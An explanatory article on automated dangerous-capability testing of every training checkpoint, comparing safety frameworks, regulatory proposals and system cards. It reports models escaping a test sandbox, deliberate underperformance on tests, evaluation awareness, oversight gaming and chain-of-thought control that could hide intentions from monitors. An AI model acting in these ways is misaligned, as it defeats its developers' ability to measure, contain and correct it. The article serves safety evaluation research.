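# Automated Dangerous Capability Evaluation on Every Training Checkpoint

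## What it means to test every checkpoint

A developer training a large AI model saves, at intervals, copies of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Each copy is a checkpoint. In automated dangerous capability evaluation on every checkpoint, a script loads each copy as it appears and runs a fixed set of tests for hazardous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting work with a pathogen. The script then scores the output and raises an alert if a score passes a preset level. The usual alternatives are to run such tests before release, or after the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount.

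The idea goes back at least to 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that researchers test at regular intervals during a training run, and that sufficiently concerning results should delay a planned run or pause one in progress. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested in a footnote that models be assessed partway through training, to reduce the risk that a newly emerged ability spreads or grows stronger. It noted that training can take several months and that companies commonly make checkpoint copies anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that firms also forecast, before training, what the model will be able to do at each stage, and then check the forecasts against measured ability.

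Developers have reason to test a model before it is finished, because one that can act on its own, deceive its testers, or help a sophisticated adversary who steals the weights could be dangerous while it is still in training. Testing for some other hazards can reasonably wait. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, notes that misuse by people with few resources mostly becomes a serious concern after wide release.

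### Training and its saved copies

What a checkpoint is depends on the phase of training. In pretraining, a language model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *No Second Run* (2026), a technical report from SII and Xinxu AI, describes a run of 11.8 trillion tokens over three months. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly.

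Post-training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task repeatedly, a reward signal scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from a program that checks the result, such as whether code works. Some developers add a phase between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, that uses more selected data.

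Developers save checkpoints mostly for routine reasons. If a machine fails, they can restart the run from the last checkpoint. They also compare checkpoints to see whether the data and settings are working, and in post-training they may keep several candidates and choose among them. Most of the checkpoints needed for dangerous capability evaluations therefore already exist.

### What the tests measure

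A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Developers' policies set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Testers can rarely measure directly whether a model has reached that level. As Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, nobody can let an amateur build a biological weapon to see whether the model helps, so evaluators use proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

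Capability differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the difference with a set of about 400 chemistry questions and an open-ended version of it. Two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-4o and o1, had similar accuracy, at 70 to 75 percent, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. A test that scored refusals as failures would have made o1 look much less capable than it was. This matters because someone with access to the weights can remove refusal behaviour by fine-tuning.

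Testers therefore need a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals, and accepts that this may require making a separate variant. With a pretraining checkpoint, the problem is nearly the reverse, because the developer has not yet trained it to refuse but it may not follow the test's instructions.

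Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score as tested and the score after strong elicitation. It can be large. Google DeepMind's paper cites an improvement of up to twentyfold on one cybersecurity benchmark. The paper's target is the performance a motivated bad actor could extract with comparable effort, though it describes how much effort is enough as an open question.

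### From saved weights to an alert

When the training program writes a checkpoint to storage, a scheduler starts a test job on other machines. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a multilingual model for European languages, describes this arrangement for ordinary quality benchmarks. The team saved checkpoints at predefined intervals and scored them on a separate cluster, so that testing and training did not compete for hardware. Training continues during the tests, so if they take six hours, the results describe the model as it was six hours earlier.

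The job then has to make the checkpoint usable, and one way is to change the test. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 family of models, reports keeping only benchmarks whose scores were stable over training and agreed with performance after post-training. The team reworked the others with lightly worded instructions or fill-in-the-blank formats, which are easier for a model that mainly continues text.

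The other way is to change the checkpoint by giving a copy of it brief instruction tuning. *No Second Run* did this with about 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the untuned checkpoints' average score stayed between 64 and 66, while the tuned checkpoints' average rose from 70.54 to 72.93. These were general benchmarks, and the two averages used different sets of them. The paper also did not repeat the tuning with different random seeds, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be noise. Still, a hazard suite that ran only on untuned checkpoints could plausibly miss a similar rise in dangerous capabilities.

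Multiple-choice tests need little containment, but agent tasks, in which the model runs commands and uses tools, need an isolated environment, or sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for workloads that execute model-generated code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet. Testing every checkpoint would require starting and resetting such environments each time, without a person watching every run.

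A grader then turns output into a score. For a multiple-choice question, the script compares the chosen option with the key. For an agent task, it can check whether the model reached a goal, such as reading a protected file, or how many milestones it passed on the way. Partial credit is useful because a rise from two milestones to four gives some warning before the model completes the whole task. Written answers are harder to grade because they need a human reader or a second model.

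Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. The Ling team dealt with this by using Pass@k, which measures whether at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints before testing. Weight averaging smooths the curve, but it is awkward for a safety log because the tested model is a blend that never existed during the training run.

Finally, the system stores the score and compares it with an alert threshold, which the developer sets in advance, using statistical methods, below the capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which defines alert thresholds as a way to flag that a critical level "may be reached before a risk assessment is conducted again". An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, it may indicate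 a broken test setup or deliberate underperformance by the model. Deliberate underperformance would normally require evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested.

### Two tiers of testing

An alert from the automated suite (the script and its fixed tests) starts a full assessment but does not establish that the model is dangerous. The full assessment is slower and uses strong elicitation, expert red-teaming (specialists trying to draw out harmful performance) or trials with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that assessments built mostly on automated benchmarks take days, while closer work on a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. Trials that compare people working with and without the model are more demanding, and the Forum doubts that developers can run them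 on every model, let alone every checkpoint.

OpenAI's framework has the same two tiers but applies them to deployments rather than to each checkpoint. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated and have "indicative thresholds". "Deep Dives" gather further evidence through red-teaming, expert consultation or laboratory studies. An internal group of company leaders reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs a Deep Dive.

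The main trade-off is that a suite cheap enough to run on every checkpoint measures less than a full assessment, and it can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A high score may reflect textbook knowledge that would not help anyone in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats some evaluations as able to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not treat a pass as establishing that it has.

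Ruling out a capability threshold is harder than it sounds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best prompts, tools or fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework describes any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A developer can therefore use a test score to rule out a threshold only if it leaves a margin. Suppose the threshold corresponds to 60 percent on some test after strong elicitation, and strong elicitation usually adds 25 points. If checkpoints are tested without strong elicitation, an alert at 50 percent would come too late, and the developer would need to set it at 35 percent or below.

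The arithmetic works only if the gap stays about the same from one checkpoint to the next, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. In *No Second Run*, the rank correlation between scores before and after tuning (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.796 for 13 earlier checkpoints but only 0.438 for 10 later ones. This suggests that a raw score can be a poor guide to which late checkpoint is strongest, though ten checkpoints with similar scores are a weak basis for a general rule.

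### Spacing tests by compute

These weaknesses may be a reason to do fewer assessments and do them well. Google DeepMind's paper assumes that evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice" and describes the common solution as a safety buffer, which developers measure in months or in effective compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a run that uses it counts as twice the compute.

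The reasoning is that a model which passes its assessment today is at least one buffer away from the capability threshold, so training can continue until the buffer is used up. This holds if ability grows predictably with effective compute. Frequent testing replaces much of that assumption with observation. (It still assumes that nothing drastic happens between one checkpoint and the next, but the interval is far shorter.)

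In a hypothetical run, a developer trains for 100 days, using one unit of effective compute a day. It runs a full assessment each time effective compute has grown fourfold, on days 25 and 100, and saves a checkpoint every five days. On a set of network-intrusion tasks, the model scores 2 percent at 6.25 units and 4 percent at 25, so a simple extrapolation gives 8 percent at 100 units, below the alert threshold of 20 percent.

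| Day | Automated score | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | Scheduled full assessment |
| 40 | 5% | |
| 60 | 8% | |
| 65 | 31% | Alert, if a script tests every checkpoint |
| 80 | 44% | |
| 100 | 52% | Scheduled full assessment |

If the developer assesses the model only on days 25 and 100, it spends five weeks training and storing a model with a skill it does not know about, under security measures chosen for a weaker model. Running a script on every checkpoint would raise an alert on day 65, and a ten-day full assessment could then confirm the skill by day 75. The early alert depends on the suite being able to detect the skill. If the model needed a tool that the script did not provide, its score might stay at 8 percent until the end of the run.

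Real scores can also jump when training changes phase. *How2Everything* (2026) tested saved copies of OLMo-2, a family of openly released models, on writing how-to procedures. The smallest model's score rose from 0.06 to 1.59 over about 1.9 million pretraining steps (updates of the weights), then reached 6.39 after mid-training. The test is harmless, the scores are low, and part of the jump may come from the model learning to format its answers properly, which the score alone can't settle. But a developer who extrapolated from the pretraining scores would have greatly underestimated the score after mid-training.

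Post-training raises the same problem for compute-based schedules. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before, and gives this as a reason for evaluations that can keep up with more frequent deployments. If a short stretch of reinforcement learning adds a large skill, a schedule based on multiples of compute will miss it. The scheduled full assessment is still useful, and a developer could keep it while using the automated suite to monitor the model between assessments.

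### How many checkpoints is "every"

Testing every checkpoint, taken literally, requires a large number of tests. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) examined a public pretraining run that has 154 released checkpoints over 143,000 steps, most of them 1,000 steps apart. It evaluated only 123 of them, even though the study was about the course of training. Developers may also save extra copies purely for crash recovery and soon overwrite them, so a policy of testing every checkpoint has to specify which copies count.

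*No Second Run* comes closest, among the technical reports above, to literally testing every checkpoint. Its team ran dozens of evaluations on every intermediate checkpoint, but these were general benchmarks rather than tests for dangerous capabilities, and the ranking comparison with tuned scores covered only 23 checkpoints. OpenAI's framework provides for much less testing. If forecasts suggest a severe risk during development, the company will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to cover. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that some developers had begun building dashboards to track capability indicators in real time, but said this was not yet established practice.

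Testing only selected checkpoints is cheaper and may well be sensible, particularly if the developer picks the moments when training changes phase. But it brings back a smaller version of the compute-spacing problem. A developer who tested every tenth checkpoint in that run of 154 would get about 15 readings, and for most of the run each reading would have to represent 10,000 steps, or 7 percent of the training.

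## What safety policies and proposals ask for during training

Companies and regulators mostly schedule tests by computing power, calendar time or stage of development, and they make their heaviest demands just before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that introduced such policies in 2023, counted twelve of them and found that evaluation typically takes place before deployment, during training and after deployment. Evaluation "during training" could mean anything from one test halfway through a run to a test on each of several hundred checkpoints.

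### Early proposals

*Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that developers assess their models for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately afterwards. In a more tentative footnote, it states that requiring tests of partly trained models "may be sensible", but it gives no interval. Its graded responses to an assessment concern deployment. If a developer finds severe risks that it cannot reduce with enough confidence, the paper recommends that it keep the model off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

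The paper also lists qualities that future tests should have, including several that matter for testing at scale: being cheap, automatable, safe to run and strongly indicative of a dangerous capability. These qualities conflict with each other. According to the paper, testers in 2023 mostly picked an undesirable behaviour and probed for it with ad hoc techniques. This approach can be informative, but it can't run unattended on a hundred checkpoints.

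Requiring a licence for development itself could give such a recommendation legal force. The paper compares this to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need to fly in the United States. A licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper warns that regulating too early could lock in immature methods and burden smaller developers.

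### Forecasts for each stage of training

*Certified Safe* turns the general recommendation into a procedure that borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A firm that planned to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) would need permission from a hypothetical regulator, the Federal AI Administration. No model in 2024 had used that much computation.

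Before training, the firm applies for authorization. Its application covers the model, the training data, the number of operations for each phase, safety measures, and the security of the data centres. It also includes checkpoint capability estimates, which are predictions of how well the model will perform, for example on benchmarks, at various checkpoints during the run. Each prediction has a tolerance range to allow for statistical noise and uncertainty.

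The firm can base its predictions on scaling laws, which are equations fitted to earlier training runs. They relate computing power and data to loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text. The firm then converts the predicted loss into a predicted benchmark score. It can also argue from the abilities of earlier models or from improvements in design. A board of officials and independent experts examines the reasoning, and the firm is unlikely to get authorization if the regulator cannot confirm that it is sound. A very novel model may have wide tolerance ranges, but the firm is expected to refine its estimates as training goes on.

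The forecasts determine how much protection the run needs. The firm has a reason to make them accurate, because overestimating capability means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating it risks closer scrutiny or a pause.

During training, the firm tests checkpoints after some elicitation, such as fine-tuning, and compares the scores with its forecasts. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the firm must revise its later forecasts. It doesn't have to explain the unexpected score, since nobody may know the cause, but it must restore confidence, either by getting the revised forecasts right or by showing that the new abilities are no cause for significant concern. If the revised forecasts end up well above the original ones, the firm must strengthen safety and security for the rest of the run.

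The board can also pause training. The schematic's example is a model that, a third of the way through training, already matches the best existing systems and is likely to improve substantially. The board may also stop a run if its new forecasts would probably have led the regulator to refuse authorization in the first place.

Comparing checkpoint scores with a firm's forecast can give a warning that a fixed alert threshold can't. Suppose a firm forecasts that its model will solve 30 percent of a set of hard programming tasks a third of the way through training, give or take 4 points, and 45 percent at the end. The checkpoint at that first stage scores 41 percent. This doesn't trigger a full assessment if the alert threshold is 60 percent, but it is 7 points above the top of the forecast range, so the firm has misjudged how quickly the model is learning. If the firm now forecasts 70 percent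 by the end of the run, the regulator can require better security months before the model reaches that score.

The schematic acknowledges that its method of converting loss into benchmark scores may fail to predict abilities that appear suddenly, which is partly why it includes checks during training. It also recommends hierarchical evaluation at frequent checkpoints, which is close to an automated suite backed by full assessments. The developer runs small tests very often, medium-sized tests often and the full suite at regular intervals.

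However, the incentives are weaker than they look. The firm runs the tests, and a score above the range delays it and costs it money, so it has a reason to put little effort into elicitation. *Certified Safe* recognizes that firms might report fraudulent results, and gives the regulator powers of inspection. Weak elicitation is harder to catch than a false number because the reported score is real. A firm could also set very wide tolerance ranges so that its predictions are rarely wrong. The regulator would have to judge both the elicitation effort and the width of the ranges without having trained the model itself.

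### Compute intervals in company policies

Developers' early policies used compute intervals instead of forecasts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Under another provision, quoted in *Certified Safe*, before advancing to one capability level, Anthropic had to define the next, with a safety buffer. A revision in October 2024 lengthened the three-month interval to six months. Version 3 followed in February 2026 and may have different requirements.

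Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set wider spacing between tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to use early warning evaluations, which a model should pass some time before it reaches a capability threshold. This early warning provides the safety buffer that such wide spacing needs. If a model passed these evaluations, the company would draw up a response plan.

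OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for the most frequent testing of the three. OpenAI said it would evaluate models before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including at every doubling of effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough.

The choice among these multiples determines how many tests a run requires and when. Suppose a new run will use ten times the effective compute of the last model its developer assessed, at a steady rate. A sixfold rule requires one test during the run, when training is 60 percent complete. A fourfold rule also requires one, at 40 percent. A doubling rule requires three, at 20, 40 and 80 percent. Even the doubling rule leaves long stretches of training without a required test, and none of the rules requires one during the last stretch, when the model is most capable.

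### OpenAI's shift to deployments

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped the doubling rule. OpenAI now applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold and that its existing safeguards don't address. Every covered model goes through the Scalable Evaluations before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group, reads the results and can then ask for Deep Dives.

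A likely reason for the change is that compute had become a worse guide to capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, some improvements no longer needed a major new training run. Tests tied to deployment would catch those improvements, but only once the company was preparing to use the model.

This creates a gap at Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs security controls during development and safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model.

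The response therefore applies during a training run, while the routine tests come before deployment. The framework narrows this gap with its forecast-based test of a selected checkpoint, and the advisory group can request a Deep Dive when automated results suggest that a model is near Critical. Both provisions depend on having a forecast or a score, and running an automated suite on every checkpoint would supply the score.

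The framework also briefly covers models that deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI says it would either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The upper bound is probably more practical for a suite that runs without supervision, but it would make alerts more frequent.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

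### Trigger points in the European code

Among regulatory documents, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to describing an automated suite. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, asks for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout the model's life. These lighter evaluations may be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation.

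Developers run the lighter tests at trigger points, which they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. The Code suggests basing these points on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to produce answers) or affordances (the tools and permissions the model has). Developers must take the results into account when deciding how to reduce risks.

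Under the Code, a developer could name every saved checkpoint as a trigger point, or just three points in a long training run. The value of the provision depends on how critically the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, reads the developer's justification.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both the EU rules and California's law on frontier AI. The framework's risk assessment covers models deployed externally and some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A checkpoint that nobody has used yet seems to fall outside that scope.

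### Permission to continue a run

After its models escaped a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI announced new requirements in August about model behaviour during training. They call for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (acting as the developer intends) throughout training. They also call for monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the company's Sol model. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

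Propensity monitoring can catch a harmful act between two checkpoints, which a periodic test can't. But it works only if the model does something suspicious. A model that could help design a pathogen may do nothing suspicious if it spends its training on programming tasks. Propensity monitoring and capability testing therefore detect different failures, and a strict rule on one does not make up for a loose rule on the other.

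In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that the same rigour is hard to achieve for AI because new abilities appear at each level of capability.

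According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically.

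The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should also track evaluation awareness, or whether models recognize tests, and set specific blocking thresholds for it. This part of the guidelines most resembles a scripted test with a stopping rule, but it measures whether other test results can be trusted, so a model could stay below the threshold while its dangerous capabilities grew.

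The same report describes another use for checkpoints, in which developers take them from frontier runs and, after a safety analysis, have them attack the sandboxes and research systems meant to contain the model. The main purpose is to find and close weaknesses in the defences, but the attacks also provide some evidence about the checkpoint's hacking ability. Other measures include keeping tamper-proof records of what models do and penalizing models that exploit flaws in their training tasks.

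The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. This is a sensible place to start because models act with tools in that phase, but they acquire much of their factual knowledge in pretraining. A developer could follow the guidelines exactly and still finish pretraining without testing any checkpoint for knowledge of biological weapons.

OpenAI described a simpler set of gates in November 2026. Its models pass through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and each move to the next stage requires a safety review. During training, the company also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

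### A capability limit based on prediction error

A later OpenAI proposal would make capability measurement central again. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want common standards under which companies would show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

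Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating perplexity requires no written answers or grader, so a developer could easily do it on every checkpoint, including raw pretraining checkpoints that can't yet follow instructions.

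Perplexity is a poor measure of hazard on its own, since it averages over all kinds of text and can hide a large gain in a narrow skill. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

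### Whether any document requires every checkpoint

None of these documents clearly requires a dangerous capability evaluation on every checkpoint. *Certified Safe* comes closest, because it expects a firm to save many checkpoints during a run and to perform rigorous evaluations "at these checkpoints", which could mean all of them. But the firm only has to supply forecasts for "various" checkpoints, and results can only be compared with forecasts at those checkpoints. Its tests also measure general performance, and it addresses hazards through separate safety measures. OpenAI's 2023 promise to test as often as necessary could have led to testing every checkpoint in practice, but the company replaced it.

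| Document | Trigger | Type of test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | During and immediately after training, with no fixed interval | Dangerous capability evaluation | Limits on deployment, according to risk |
| *Certified Safe* | Checkpoints that have forecasts | Benchmarks after elicitation | Revised forecasts, stronger security, possible pause |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Tests for the next capability level | Pause if safeguards are not ready |
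| Google DeepMind's 2024 framework | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Early warning evaluations | Response plan |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Covered deployment, or a selected checkpoint if forecasts justify it | Scalable Evaluations, then Deep Dives if needed | Safeguards at High, halt at Critical until safeguards exist |
| EU Code of Practice | Points that the developer chooses and justifies | Lighter-touch evaluations, which may be automated | Changes to risk mitigation where results call for them |
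| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Continuation of a frontier reinforcement learning run | Review of safety documentation, with live monitoring | Possible veto, automatic pause after an unanswered urgent alert |
| OpenAI's later proposal, as InfoCom reports it | Approach to a set capability limit | Perplexity and other evaluations | Proof of adequate safeguards |

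## What developers report doing during training

Developers may test unfinished models more often than their policies require. Under OpenAI's governance framework, risk assessment "may take place" during development. The main public record of actual practice is the system card, which developers publish with a new model to describe its training, tests and safeguards. Some mention tests on unfinished versions, usually briefly.

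### GPT-4.5

In its GPT-4.5 system card (February 2025), OpenAI reports that it ran automated Preparedness Framework evaluations throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model at the time, but the company did not consider it a frontier model, and it scored below o1 on most of these evaluations.

OpenAI describes the tests during training in one sentence, without giving the interval between tests, the number of checkpoints or a list of tests. Its cybersecurity evaluation shows what an automated suite could contain. OpenAI used more than 100 publicly available capture-the-flag challenges, which require the solver to break into a system or analyse a program to find a hidden string of text. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The model worked in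 Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and could run commands there much as a person would. A script can easily score these challenges because the string is either right or wrong.

OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge and recorded pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

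pass@12 = 1 − (1 − p)^12.

A challenge that the model solves once in 20 attempts has a pass@12 of 46 percent. The measure is useful for early warning because it detects skills that are still unreliable. GPT-4.5 solved 53 percent of high-school challenges, 16 percent of collegiate challenges and 2 percent of professional challenges. OpenAI judged that these results fell short of its threshold for medium risk.

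The figures are for the model with its safety measures in place, so refusals may have lowered them. OpenAI did not publish how the scores changed over training with these figures, so a reader can't tell whether the 16 percent built up over months of pretraining or appeared in the last weeks of post-training. A developer would need to know this to decide how often to test. It is also unclear whether OpenAI used the same test design during training. That design requires at least 1,600 agent runs for each checkpoint, and a smaller version would have been a reasonable choice.

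OpenAI also cautions in the card that its confidence intervals for single-attempt success rates can be too narrow for small test sets, especially when a problem's success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. It calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. If a checkpoint fails a challenge 16 times out of 16, every resample contains 16 failures, and the interval for that challenge has zero width. Yet a model with a true success rate of 17 percent would fail 16 times in a row about one time in twenty. This matters especially for early checkpoints, where repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability than the intervals suggest.

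METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. OpenAI gave METR some internal results and helped interpret them. METR ran quick experiments on autonomy and AI research tasks, using agent software tuned for o1. The model performed between GPT-4o and o1, in line with OpenAI's benchmark figures. METR estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50 percent reliability.

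METR criticizes the arrangement in its part of the card, saying that capability evaluations on a fully trained model let third parties give only limited assurances about safety. It suggested that testing during development, testing for deliberate underperformance and allowing for known elicitation gaps may all be important. A week with one earlier checkpoint does little to address that concern, though it did let an outsider compare its own numbers with OpenAI's.

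### Six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company ran evaluations throughout training to see how capabilities related to catastrophic risk developed, which it had not done for earlier releases. It tested six checkpoints: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only previews, two release candidates and the final model. It generally repeated every evaluation on each checkpoint, but prioritized the later ones because they were more like the model it would release. All six had some fine-tuning, so none was a raw pretraining checkpoint.

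Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic used early snapshots to adapt its tests to this mode before it needed them for the release decision.

No snapshot was best at everything. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so a developer who tests only the final model can miss a higher score from a few weeks earlier. Refusals may explain part of the variation, since two of the snapshots were helpful-only and the release candidates presumably were not, but that would also be a reason not to rely on the final model's score.

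Anthropic dealt with this by giving, in its internal capabilities report, the highest score that any version achieved on each test. If one snapshot scored 40 percent on a biology test and 20 percent on a cyber test, and the final model scored 34 and 25, the report would give 40 and 25, a combination neither achieved. Noise also inflates the highest score. If six snapshots had the same true ability, and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the six would on average be almost 4 points too high. For a safety decision, overestimating a model's capabilities is better than underestimating them.

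The report went to Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for its scaling policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The public card gives results for the final model unless it specifies otherwise, so readers learn that the snapshots differed but mostly can't see by how much.

Anthropic also used automated tests to avoid repeating human uplift trials, which are slow and measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. It had run the trials on an earlier snapshot. Instead of repeating them on the final model, it checked that the final model's scores on all automated evaluations fell within the distribution for that snapshot. This is one of the more convincing uses for a suite that runs on every checkpoint, because a developer could keep relying on a slow trial's result for as long as the automated scores remained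 stable. It depends on the automated tests detecting any change that would matter to the participants. A later checkpoint might, for example, explain laboratory technique much more clearly without answering any more multiple-choice questions correctly.

Anthropic released the model under its AI Safety Level 2 standard, the lower of the two sets of safeguards it was considering, but warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need Level 3. According to the card for its next models, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2. Anthropic had based the warning on recent CBRN testing, which included trials with people as well as scripted tests, so automated tests alone might not have led to it.

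### System cards in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's cards had a regular section for this information. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it is called "Iterative model evaluations" and takes up less than a page. Anthropic decided not to make that model generally available because of its capabilities.

OpenAI has published more about how some properties changed during training, although these are mostly propensities, not capabilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often the model showed verbalized metagaming, which means reasoning in its chain of thought (the text it writes while working on a problem) about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The rate rose slightly over training, by an amount that varied with the dataset. The card also plots oversight gaming, in which the model appears to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. A second model,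 GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the chain of thought and makes the judgement.

These curves are hard to interpret, for reasons that would also affect a capability curve. OpenAI used the same reasoning effort setting at each point, but how much the model reasons at that setting may change during training. The oversight-gaming rate counts only runs in which the model behaved acceptably, and the share of such runs also changes, so two points on the curve may be based on rather different sets of runs.

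The card measures chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lowercase letters. This ability is plausibly connected to severe harm, because a model that controls its reasoning well may be able to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads it. OpenAI tests it by adding one such instruction to questions from existing benchmarks. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.1 percent. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability increased especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models, and that it is still investigating why. The card's percentages compare different models and don't show when in Astra's training the increase happened, so a score for each checkpoint might have narrowed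 down the cause.

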